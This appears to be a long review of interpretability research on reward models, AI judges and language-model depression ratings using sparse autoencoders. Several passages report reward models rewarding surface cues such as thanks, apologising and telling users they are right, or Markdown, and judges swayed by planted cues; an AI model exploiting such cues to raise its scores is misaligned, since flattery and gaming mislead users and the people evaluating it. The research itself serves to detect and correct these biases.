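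The author used gradient estimates, averaged over four intermediate strengths, to pick 300 features, then ablated them one at a time. The texts were the 2,000 answer pairs with the largest differences in reward, out of roughly 155,000. Finally, the author wrote new prompts and answers that exploited what the features seemed to detect.

One feature was active on "I don't know" and lowered the reward. In one pair of answers, removing it raised the preferred answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other answer's reward unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. That increase of 1.23 is large for this model, whose rewards for preferred and rejected answers differed by only 1.04 on average. In a test prompt, "I don't know" got a lower reward than the irrelevant sentence "Paris is the capital of France." Removing the feature narrowed this gap but didn't close it, and punctuation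 accounted for some of what remained.

Several other features were active on parts of web addresses, such as "https", slashes and ".com", and they also lowered the reward. A made-up address scored worse than the irrelevant sentence about Paris. Removing the top five of these features didn't close the gap either. Many of them had similar decoder directions, so the SAE had probably split one property into several features.

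Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably. One feature was active on "No problem" only if a "thank you" came before it. Removing this feature and three related ones brought the reward back to that of the plain answer in only two of the altered versions. Having the chatbot apologise and tell the user they were right also raised the reward.

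The author and the commenters doubted that they could learn much about better models from this one. The author called it "pretty bad" and blamed inconsistent preference data and an old base model. One commenter objected that penalising web addresses didn't match their own preferences, and asked whether the SAE had found only the simple features and missed more sensible computations. The author's choice of examples may also have hidden sensible behaviour, since the post mentions features for staying on topic and for correct grammar but concentrates on the strange ones.

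Another commenter counted phrases in the training data and found where the model's habits came from, but also found many pairs in which a habit would favor the wrong answer. The commenter suggested that the model might score ordinary answers more sensibly than these unusual test prompts. The author thought this was likely for the thanks, because the chatbot in the training data apparently never used the phrase this way. The experiment shows that thanks can make the model score answers wrongly, but if the author is right, they may have little effect on its usual rewards.

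A third objection was that none of this required an SAE. AI companies already read high-scoring answers, notice that they are long or polite, and edit other answers to test the pattern. The author replied that an edit often changes several things at once, and that the features can show which change mattered. Shortening an answer, for example, might also remove its final full stop. The argument is reasonable, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

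### SARM: a reward made of features

In the forum study, removing features rarely accounted for the whole difference between two rewards. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* by making the features part of the reward model, called SARM, which they build in two stages.

The first step is to train a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. The SAE trains only on the last token of each sentence, so that its features summarise a passage instead of reacting to single words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

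They then discard the SAE's decoder and all layers of the language model above the middle one. A linear head goes directly on the feature activations. Zhang and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and train the head and the remaining layers on a dataset of about 80,000 human preferences, with the usual pairwise loss. The reward is

r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is a feature's activation at the last token of the answer and w_i is the weight the head has learned for it. There is no reconstruction error in this sum. The head receives only the feature activations, so anything the encoder misses cannot affect the reward.

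The largest SARM, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer better answers. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, its score dropped to 68.4, so the SAE training helped.

The SARM paper concludes that interpretability doesn't reduce quality, but that conclusion is based on one model. The two smaller SARMs scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model in the comparison. The main results also omit the most direct test, which would be comparing SARM with an ordinary linear head on the same half of the language model.

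Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight in the reward by a constant, and recomputed the rewards on RewardBench 2. Preferred answers to safety questions got clearly higher rewards, while rewards for all other answers stayed about the same.

Part of this result follows from the formula, because changing w_i has no effect where z_i is zero. The informative part is that the feature is active mainly on the preferred answers to safety questions. But if most of those answers are refusals, a feature for a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" would show the same pattern.

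### What the exact sum leaves out

SARM's formula also splits the difference between two rewards exactly:

r_A − r_B = Σ (z_i,A − z_i,B) w_i

Suppose a model of this type gives the invented essay a reward 0.50 higher than it gives a second essay on the same question. The "some people" feature contributes 0.35 of the difference, a citation feature contributes 0.25, and a spelling feature contributes −0.10. These contributions add up to 0.50, the full difference.

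But the sum doesn't explain why the "some people" feature is more active on the first essay. Half of the language model, 16 layers in the larger Llama, lies between the text and that activation. The 0.35 is equally exact whether the feature responds to an objection or to the phrase. An analyst still has to edit the essay to find out which, and the edit can change other activations. If one feature drops out of the top 192, another takes its place.

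The encoder stays fixed while the layers below it continue to learn from human preferences, so those layers could learn to activate a feature on any text that people like, whatever the feature responded to originally. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) name the features once this training is finished, which is the right order, but the names then depend entirely on the example texts. They acknowledge in the preprint that SAE training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

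*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes less training, but its score is no longer an exact sum of feature contributions. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses public SAEs. It compares how often each feature is active on preferred and rejected answers, and selects the 128 features with the widest margin in each direction. It then takes the dot product of the last token's activation with each of the 256 decoder directions, and a small neural network turns the results into a score.

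With about 1,000 labelled pairs and Gemma 2 9B as the language model, SparseRM was more accurate than all the reward models it was compared with on questions about truthfulness, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. It trains less than 1% as many parameters as they do. Its explanation is weaker than SARM's because the neural network can combine the 256 numbers in ways that don't split into separate contributions. Also, because the decoder directions overlap, a direction can have a nonzero dot product with the activation even when its feature is inactive, so the feature's description may not fit the number SparseRM uses.

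### SteerRM: removing a preference for formatting

Both of these methods build a new reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for one known bias in existing models and tries to remove it. Many reward models prefer answers in Markdown, a simple markup language for headings, lists and bold text, to the same answers in plain text.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and delete the markup without changing the words. They ran both versions through reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They ranked a feature highly if this difference was large on average and varied little between pairs. They kept the top 10 features from the first ten layers, because the public SAEs reconstructed later layers of the reward models badly.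 Most of the 100 best candidates were in layers 1 to 3.

SteerRM sets these 10 features to zero at every ordinary token while the model scores an answer. The test was RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The better answer has better formatting than the other in the easy pairs, the same formatting in the normal pairs, and worse formatting in the hard pairs. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models, calculated from the results for each model.

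| Six reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| 10 format features removed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

Removing the features raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.3 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 5.1. The drop on easy pairs is expected, because formatting no longer points to the right answer as strongly. The loss of accuracy is clearest on normal pairs, where formatting cannot help either answer. Accuracy on these pairs fell by about one point on average, with a small drop in all six models.

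Much of the formatting bias remains. A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on easy and hard pairs. Removing the 10 features narrowed the gap between them from 41.9 points to 29.5, a reduction of roughly 30%. Removing more features narrowed the gap further in the one model where Sun and colleagues tried it.

SteerRM also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, dropping the reconstruction error. In the layers it uses, reconstruction alone changed the rewards by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. Sun and colleagues report no run with reconstruction alone and none with random features removed.

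However, general damage is unlikely to explain the whole result. It would push all accuracies toward 50%, the level of guessing. But accuracy on hard pairs rose above 50% in five of the six models, and accuracy on normal pairs barely changed.

The same features can matter differently to different models. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and removed them from another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also uses these features to judge clarity and structure. If so, some of what looks like format bias comes from features that also support a legitimate judgement.

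The method was also tested on politeness, with 200 questions about mathematics and code. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The improvement is encouraging but amounts to only ten questions.

### Directions that bias an AI judge

AI judges respond to surface cues too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, then added cues that left the factual content unchanged. Some cues named a more or less capable model as the source, and others reported earlier reviewers' opinions.

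Negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the Llama model, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised the score by about 0.8 points. The effect didn't always match the cue's meaning, since a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score by almost half a point.

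Some of this may not be bias. If 87% of real reviewers found an answer unhelpful, a sensible judge might take that into account. Xu and colleagues count the change in score as bias because the answer itself is the same.

They looked inside the judges by comparing activations directly, without using SAE features. For three open models, they recorded the activation at the last token with and without a cue, kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, and calculated a typical difference between the two activations. They also trained classifiers to separate biased from unbiased activations, which gave related but not identical directions.

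Adding such a direction to the activation of a clean answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it from the activation of an answer with the cue brought the score nearly back to its original level. Xu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of negative cue, choosing the strength so that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid ratings. Random directions of the same length had effects at least ten times smaller.

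A direction found from large drops in score could simply represent "give a lower score" rather than a particular cue. To check this, Xu and colleagues swapped in the direction for a different cue. The correct direction moved scores 2 to 2.5 times as much as the swapped one, which moved them 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random direction. Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions are not just one shared scoring direction. But the wrong cue's direction still produced 40% to 50% of the effect, so a large part of the effect may have little to do with the particular cue.

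They claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the scores. Subtracting a direction could offset a bias that affects the score in some other way, just as turning up the heating offsets the cold from an open window.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction given by the average difference between Markdown and plain text, but this ruined the reward models, as the last row of the table shows. They conclude that splitting the activation into sparse features is necessary to remove bias. The results for AI judges suggest that this conclusion is too strong. Xu and colleagues changed one layer at a carefully chosen strength, whereas Sun and colleagues subtracted the full difference at several layers. In two of Sun and colleagues' six models, the preference for formatting reversed, with accuracy of about 20% on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones. A weaker subtraction might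 have worked better.

Ablating an SAE feature affects only the answers where it is active, whereas subtracting a fixed direction changes every answer and would probably inflate the scores of those that never contained the negative cue. An SAE can also reveal a cue that nobody suspected, as in the forum study, while Xu and colleagues had to choose their cues in advance. But a direction calculated from activations can include parts of the bias that the SAE split among many features or failed to learn.

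### Which features only look like judgements of quality

The features for "No problem", web addresses and asterisks clearly track surface cues. It is harder to tell whether a feature does so when its description sounds like a legitimate reason for a score. The table compares some descriptions from SARM and SteerRM with texts that activated the features.

| Model | Automatic description | Examples of what activates the feature |
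|---|---|---|
| SARM | Ethical considerations | Advice about sensitive information, but also an invitation to ask more questions |
| SARM | Calculations and programming | Final answers in a box, a sentence about reusable code |
| SteerRM | Sections highlighting key features of items or concepts | Asterisks that mark bold text |
| SteerRM | Data structures and functions in programming | Asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis |

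The SARM feature for ethical considerations has a positive weight, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has learned a human value. But one of their three examples of the feature is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so the model may be rewarding a polite ending. SARM would be especially prone to this because it calculates the whole reward from the last token, which comes right after any such line.

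The calculation feature also has a positive weight, but a wrong answer can be boxed too. If the feature is just as active on wrong solutions, it rewards solutions for looking finished. It could still help the model's accuracy if good answers to mathematical questions usually end with a boxed result.

The paired texts in SteerRM provide information that the automatic feature descriptions leave out. Because the words in each pair were the same, Sun and colleagues could see that one feature responded to markup. An analyst who had only its description, "sections highlighting key features", might conclude that the reward model values well-organised answers.

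A similar test would work for SARM. An analyst could add the closing line to a harmful answer, or put a box around a wrong result, and check how much the feature's contribution changes.

Surface cues are easier to confirm than judgements of quality, because adding or deleting a phrase is much easier than changing only the quality of an argument. Their prominence in these studies therefore doesn't mean that reward models use little else. After Sun and colleagues removed the 10 format features, the six models still chose the better answer in 73% of the normal pairs, where formatting was equal and guessing would give 50%, so these choices don't depend mainly on those features.

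## What features showed about scoring depression

People can check a reward model's score by reading the answer it scored, but they can't fully check a language model's depression rating this way because a text only partly shows its writer's state. Onysk and Huys studied depression scoring with both a language model and an experiment on people. They argue that mood narrows what people think about, and so affects what they write, remember and report on questionnaires. Their features come from the language model Gemma 2 9B, so they also have to connect a pattern in the model to a claim about people.

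### Eight answers and a questionnaire

Each of the 704 people in Study 1 answered eight open questions, one for each of the first eight PHQ-9 items. The ninth item, about suicidal thoughts, had no open question. The model received one open question and the person's answer at a time, followed by the matching questionnaire item and its four answer options. The prompt told the model that it was a participant in the study, so its score S is closer to a guess at what the writer would tick than to a clinical opinion.

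Everyone answered the same questions, so the questions can't reveal who is depressed, as they might in interview data. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that many models got their accuracy on a standard set of interviews from the interviewer's prompts instead of the participants' words. One way to check is to have the model rate the interviewer's side alone, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does.

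The item correlations of 0.56 to 0.78 mentioned earlier came from Gemma 2 9B, the best of five models. All five did worse on loss of interest and on slowness or restlessness. Onysk and Huys suspect that the wording of their questions caused this, because those two questions didn't include a follow-up asking for more detail, as the others did.

An earlier version of the study, *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models* (Onysk and Huys, 2025), shows how specific the answers are. It used answers from 422 people, and a Mistral model rated every PHQ-9 item from each single answer. The table gives the correlations between the model's ratings and people's own.

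| Topic of the written answer | Matching item | Best-predicted other item |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.47 | 0.51 (mood) |
| Mood | 0.74 | 0.65 (self-worth) |
| Sleep | 0.70 | 0.57 (energy) |
| Energy | 0.73 | 0.60 (interest) |
| Appetite | 0.69 | 0.39 (energy) |
| Self-worth | 0.69 | 0.66 (mood) |
| Concentration | 0.69 | 0.52 (interest) |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0.57 | 0.43 (concentration) |

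People's answers about appetite predicted the appetite item much better than any other item. But their answers about interest predicted the mood item slightly better than the interest item, and their answers about self-worth predicted both items about equally well. A good correlation on one item can therefore partly reflect how depressed the person is overall.

The scores are also strongly biased towards the middle of the scale. In the version of the paper titled *Internal narratives parameterise affective states*, the average error is roughly 0.55 minus 0.39 times the person's own answer, so scores are about 0.55 points too high for someone who ticked 0 and 0.62 too low for someone who ticked 3. Some of this bias is unavoidable, because a score between 0 and 3 can only be too high when the person's answer is 0 and too low when it is 3. Onysk and Huys suggest that the errors at the low end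 also arise because people rarely write that they don't have a symptom, which leaves the model little evidence for ruling it out.

The questionnaire may be wrong in some of these cases. For *DepressLLM* (2025), psychiatrists commented on people whose writing and PHQ-9 score disagreed. They attributed one low score to the person's poor awareness of their own mood, but also noted that the model had overemphasised past events. *Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis* reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.71 with self-reports and at 0.81 with expert judgements. The samples differed in size, so the gap only weakly suggests that self-reports are noisier than expert judgements.

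### Training features on people's answers

The supervised SAE works with one vector per person. Onysk and Huys recorded Gemma's activation at the token right after each written answer and averaged the eight vectors. They did this for every layer from the middle of the model upwards and trained a separate SAE on each. The encoder is the ordinary one without the offsets b_enc. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so each feature's decoder direction is also the direction that detects it. A second output, the projection, predicts the nine questionnaire items from the features:

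q_j = b_j + Σ_i p_ij z_i

Here q_j is the predicted answer to item j, p_ij is the weight of feature i for that item, and b_j is a constant. The targets y_j are people's own answers, rescaled so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The loss has four terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i + Σ_j (q_j − y_j)² + (1/9)(Σ_j q_j − Σ_j y_j)²

The first two terms measure reconstruction and sparsity, as in an ordinary SAE. The third penalises errors on individual items, and the fourth penalises errors in the total. If all nine predictions for a person are 0.2 too high, the third term is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 and the fourth is 1.8²/9 = 0.36. If errors of the same size mostly cancel, the fourth term is close to zero. The penalty for misjudging someone's overall severity is therefore up to twice the penalty for mixing up their symptoms.

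The training set had data from about 494 people, and the validation and test sets had about 106 people each. The smallest dictionary Onysk and Huys tried has 3,584 features, as many as there are numbers in Gemma's activation and about seven for every person in the training set. With so little data, there is no reason to expect features that a reader could name individually. Onysk and Huys work with the nine predicted scores and treat the features behind them as a subspace, a set of directions that belong together.

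On the test set, the predictions correlated with people's answers on all nine items (p < 0.001). With 106 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.32 to reach that significance level. The predictions correlated almost as strongly as Gemma's own questionnaire answers on some items, but less strongly on others. These estimates are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.50 in a sample this size would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.63.

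No open question asked about suicidal thoughts, so the SAE must have predicted the score for that item largely from what people wrote about other symptoms. It may do the same for the other items, because averaging the eight answers mixes the information about all of them.

These features are linked to depression partly because the training selected them for predicting people's PHQ-9 answers. The link also holds for new people in the test set, which shows that Gemma's activations preserve information about depression from the text, but not that Gemma uses that information in its own ratings. The earlier version of the study also found directions related to depression in Mistral's activations, using ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights. Without a comparison of the two methods on the same people, it is unclear what the sparse features add.

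### Steering the questionnaire answers

To connect the features to the score, Onysk and Huys steered Gemma's answers. For each item, they looked for the smallest change in feature activations that would raise the SAE's prediction for that item by one standard deviation without changing its predictions for the other eight. Because the change has to meet nine conditions, it needs to involve no more than nine features. They first confirmed that the SAE's predictions changed as intended, but this was almost guaranteed because they had chosen the change to produce that result.

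They then rebuilt an activation from the changed features and used it to edit Gemma's activation at the last token of the prompt, one layer after another:

h_new = h + γv

Here v is the part of the rebuilt activation perpendicular to h, and γ is the steering strength. If the two activations point in roughly opposite directions, the method first reverses h. Of eight strengths, the researchers kept the two that worked best on the validation set, 1.5 and −0.25.

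On the test set, Onysk and Huys could both raise and lower the scores for most items. The effects varied between items, and some were small or statistically unclear. They measure effects with Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, and treat values below 0.3 as small. Cohen's d is a poor guide to the size of a change on the questionnaire. If the standard deviation is that of the changes, an average rise of 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a large d of 1, although 0.05 is tiny on a scale from 0 to 3.

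A more serious problem is that v contains more than the change in the features. The rebuilt activation would differ from h even if no feature had changed, because it has reconstruction error and comes from an average over two tokens, the one after the written answer and the last one in the prompt. Suppose h is (1, 0) and the rebuilt activation, with no feature changed, is (0.8, 0.6). The part at right angles to h is (0, 0.6), so a strength of 1.5 adds (0, 0.9), an edit almost as long as h.

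Moving an item's score both up and down doesn't rule this out. Onysk and Huys moved the score by adding and subtracting v, and almost any vector that affects the score would raise it in one case and lower it in the other. They don't describe a run with the features unchanged or one with random directions. Adding only the feature changes, Σ Δz_i d_i, to the original activation would avoid the problem.

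If the effects held up in such a test, they would show that the subspace can change Gemma's answers, though Gemma might still not rely on it when nobody intervenes. To find out, an analyst could remove the subspace and check whether Gemma still rates people with severe symptoms higher than people with mild ones. The analyst could also train a second supervised SAE on Gemma's scores instead of people's answers. Directions that appear only in the SAE trained on people's answers would represent information that Gemma has but doesn't use.

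### Cheerful and hopeless diaries

In Study 2, a separate group of 553 participants listened to four short diary entries, either all cheerful or all hopeless. Onysk and Huys adapted the entries from Study 1 answers by people who scored at either extreme on the item about feeling down, depressed or hopeless. They used only answers where the model's score was within 0.75 points of the writer's own. A synthetic voice read every entry in the same flat tone.

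Participants typed out each entry from memory and then wrote a continuation of about 100 words. About half stayed in the diarist's character, and the others wrote about their own lives. Before and after the diaries, they rated their mood and the PHQ-9 items on sliding scales and tried to recall 18 words they had memorised at the start. Everyone also rewrote their earlier answers about mood and energy more positively.

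The table shows how the group with hopeless diaries differed from the group with cheerful ones. The rows use different scales, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared between rows.

| Change after the diaries | Hopeless minus cheerful | p |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | −0.10 | < 0.001 |
| Positive tone of the recalled words | −0.11 | < 0.001 |
| PHQ-9 item on feeling down | 0.02 | 0.048 |
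| SAE score of the rewritten answers | 0.15 | 0.152 |

The effect on mood is the most convincing, although its test seems to cover only about 260 people, judging by the degrees of freedom. There was no neutral diary, so the comparison can't show whether the cheerful entries lifted people's mood or the hopeless ones lowered it. The groups also started about one point apart on the PHQ-9, but the analysis accounts for this.

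The recall result may have a simpler explanation than a change in mood. Some of the memorised words also appear in the diaries. The cheerful diaries contain "joyful" and several uses of "happy", and the hopeless ones contain "tired" and "hopeless". Participants had just listened to these words twice and typed many of them, which could make the words easier to recall regardless of mood. Repeating the test with words that don't appear in the diaries would show whether this explains the result.

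The questionnaire item asks about the past two weeks, which writing a diary can't change. Any shift in the answers must therefore come from how people judge or report those weeks, which would mean the outcome Y depends on what someone has just read and written. But the evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.048. Before the analysis, Onysk and Huys excluded ten people whose answers to this item had changed unusually much, and a result so close to the significance threshold could depend on that choice. They also asked participants whether they had answered to please the researchers. Adjusting for this didn't alter the results, though people may not notice or admit that they did so.

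The fourth row is a null result. Everyone had instructions to be positive, and both groups' texts became more positive, so this measure was unlikely to reveal a lasting difference.

### From Gemma's subspace to a state in people

Onysk and Huys conclude that narratives both reflect and alter mood and thinking "through a common latent space". This conclusion depends on the SAE as well as the diaries. They applied the SAE to people's written continuations of the diaries and found that its score for feeling down differed strongly between the groups. This shows that the SAE recognises mood in a new kind of text, but not that the writers felt down themselves, because someone who continues a hopeless diary in character will write hopeless sentences in any mood.

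They also report that the SAE score predicted the changes in mood, recall and the questionnaire item. But these analyses pool the two groups, which already differed in what they wrote and in how their mood changed. The group with hopeless diaries scored 2.41 higher on the SAE's measure, and each point went with a 0.03 fall in mood. That implies a mood difference of about 0.07 between the groups, and the actual difference was 0.10. So the pooled result could arise even if the SAE score was unrelated to mood within each group.

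A separate analysis used a text-similarity metric instead of the SAE to compare each continuation with the original diaries. Greater similarity was associated with a larger change in mood for the cheerful diaries (p = 0.034) and a larger change in the questionnaire item for the hopeless ones (p = 0.041), but the result for recall was not significant. This is weak evidence of a link, since both p-values are just under 0.05 and the analysis covered three measures and two groups.

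The experiment on people thus supports the claim that working with an emotional text changes mood and probably what people recall soon afterwards. The model analysis supports the claim that Gemma's activations contain information about the depressive content of a text. Neither tests whether mood, memory and self-report share one underlying state. Either a shared state or separate effects of the diary on each measure would produce the pattern in the table. Onysk and Huys say that future studies should manipulate the limits on what people consider, and test how specific the subspace is, since Study 2 covered only one dimension of mood.

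A stronger test of the model would use an SAE trained without the questionnaire answers, such as a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B. An analyst could pick the features that most affect Gemma's answer to the sleep item, label them using other texts, and then check in new people whether they correlate with reported problems with sleep but not with appetite. A match would be stronger evidence than it is now, because the SAE would not have been trained to produce it.

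Some evidence suggests that such features exist. *pSAE-chiatry* searched SAEs for the smaller Gemma 2 2B and found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness. Strengthening one of the suicide features changed the model's output. The search found no features for mania or paranoia, so an ordinary SAE may also lack a feature for some PHQ-9 symptoms. A missing feature would not prove that the symptom has no effect on the model's scores.

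If the supervised SAE stays, a useful control would be to train one on questionnaire answers shuffled among people. That SAE should fail on the test set, and steering with it should have much less effect than steering with the real one. For Study 2, the SAE score should predict changes within each group better than an ordinary sentiment score for the same text. Otherwise, the depression subspace may be measuring little more than how negative the writing is.

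## How much of the model's reasoning the features recover

Onysk and Huys found that Gemma's activations contain information about depression. Showing that Gemma's rating depends on this information takes more evidence, and showing the steps Gemma takes from a written answer to a rating takes more still. When people say that features explain a model's reasoning, they often mean that the features show these steps.

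In the invented example, a feature or probe that detects opposing views in new essays, regardless of wording, would show that the model represents those views. To show that the score depends on them, an analyst has to remove the feature and edit the text. A claim that the model detects an objection, checks whether the writer answers it, and raises the score only if so needs more evidence. The analyst has to show that each step exists, that each later step depends on the one before, and that the effect on the score passes through them in that order.

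Features from one layer can't show how the steps in the model's reasoning depend on each other. At layer 12, a feature for opposing views and a feature for answered objections may both be active, and removing either may lower the score. But the model could have computed one from the other, or both separately from the text.

Testing the steps in the model's reasoning requires features from at least two layers. The analyst removes the opposing-view feature at layer 8 and checks whether the answered-objection feature at layer 16 weakens, then repeats the removal while holding the later feature at its original activation. If the removal lowers the score by 0.20 in the first run and by 0.05 in the second, about 0.15 of the effect passes through the later feature, assuming the effects are additive.

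### Following features across layers

Testing pairs of features this way is slow, and SAEs don't show which pairs to test. Each SAE is trained on a single layer, which makes it hard to track what a feature contributes to later layers, as Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) point out in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*.

An attribution graph maps these links for a single text, usually with transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

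With these features in place of the MLPs, the links are easy to calculate. If A is an earlier feature and B a later one at the same token, A's direct contribution to B's input is

z_A (w_B · d_A)

Here z_A is A's activation, d_A is the direction that A adds, and w_B is the encoder row of B. If z_A is 2.0 and the dot product of d_A and w_B is 0.3, A contributes 0.6 to B's input. If B's total input is 1.5, A supplies 40% of it. For features at different tokens, the formula also has to include how attention transforms the direction as it moves between tokens. The graph runs from the words of the essay through the features to the logits of the ratings, and the analyst usually keeps only the larger contributions.

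The calculation holds attention fixed, so it can show that information about the opposing view reached the end of the prompt, but not why attention selected it. This is a serious gap for essay ratings, because information from the essay can affect the score only if attention carries it to the last token.

Transcoders also miss part of each MLP's output. A graph can include the missing parts as extra nodes, but these nodes have no description, so any path through them is unexplained. If the model runs on the features alone, the errors build up from layer to layer.

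Even an accurate transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the model. If the phrase "some people" and opposing views nearly always occur together, a transcoder feature could respond to the phrase while the original MLP responds to the opposing view itself. Every path in a graph is therefore a hypothesis to test by ablation in the original model. Each graph covers only one essay, and the model may score another essay through a different path.

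Kaneko and colleagues train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. In eight language models, this produced stronger links between neighbouring layers than other methods did. Because the training rewards such links, the researchers treat interventions and ablations as the main evidence.

### Completeness

A list of features also needs a measure of how much of the score it leaves out. Completeness is

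C = (S_K − S_0) / (S_full − S_0)

S_full is the unchanged model's score, S_K is the score when the analyst keeps only the selected features, and S_0 is the score when the analyst keeps none. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, with the score in place of the loss.

Suppose the invented essay's score is 3.50 normally, 3.30 with only ten selected features, and 3.00 with none. Completeness is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

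If S_K and S_0 both leave out the reconstruction error, even the full set of features may not reach a completeness of 1. This essay's score with the SAE's complete reconstruction was 3.42, which is a completeness of 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. The ten features therefore recover about 71% of what all the features recover.

A completeness of 0.6 doesn't mean that the features recover 60% of the model's reasoning. Ten features from the last layers that amount to "about to write a 4" could have a completeness near 1 and explain almost nothing. Two lists with no features in common could both reach 0.6 if the model represents the same information twice. Completeness can also exceed 1 if a list leaves out the features that lower the score. If such a list gave a score of 3.70, its completeness would be 0.70/0.50 = 1.4.

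The result also depends on what "none" means. Setting the features to their averages is less likely to disrupt the model than setting them to zero, but S_0 is then probably close to the score of a typical essay. If this essay is also typical, the denominator is close to zero. If S_0 were 3.48, for example, a change of 0.02 in S_K would change completeness by 1, so it helps to also report the average absolute difference between S_full and S_K over many essays.

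### Different random seeds

Completeness is measured for one SAE's features, but another SAE for the same layer may divide the activation differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

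Two SAEs trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Unshared features can still have good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated.

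Another seed might have produced no "some people" feature at all, so a list of top features may not be an inventory of what the model uses. The ablation result still stands, because removing that direction changed the score.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with 16,384 features each, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. However, the dictionaries were smaller, and the criterion for a match was looser, since only the decoder directions had to be similar.

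The unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. These results are averages over general text, though, so a feature that rarely matters there may still matter for essay scores.

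The unstable features also covered much the same space in every SAE. In the earlier example of three directions at equal angles around a circle, one SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match. But both sets can describe every point on the plane. If an important feature has no match in a second SAE, the analyst can look for a group of features that together cover its direction and ablate the whole group.

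Agreement between public SAEs can be misleading too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. The shared seed may partly explain why features in neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope are similar, so their similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The amount of training text matters as well, because the features keep changing after many quality measures have levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict criterion, 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Even two full-length runs may disagree, so 100% is not a realistic target. Still, the features of an SAE trained on a few million tokens are unlikely to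 be reproducible, however good the reconstruction.

### Different dictionary sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

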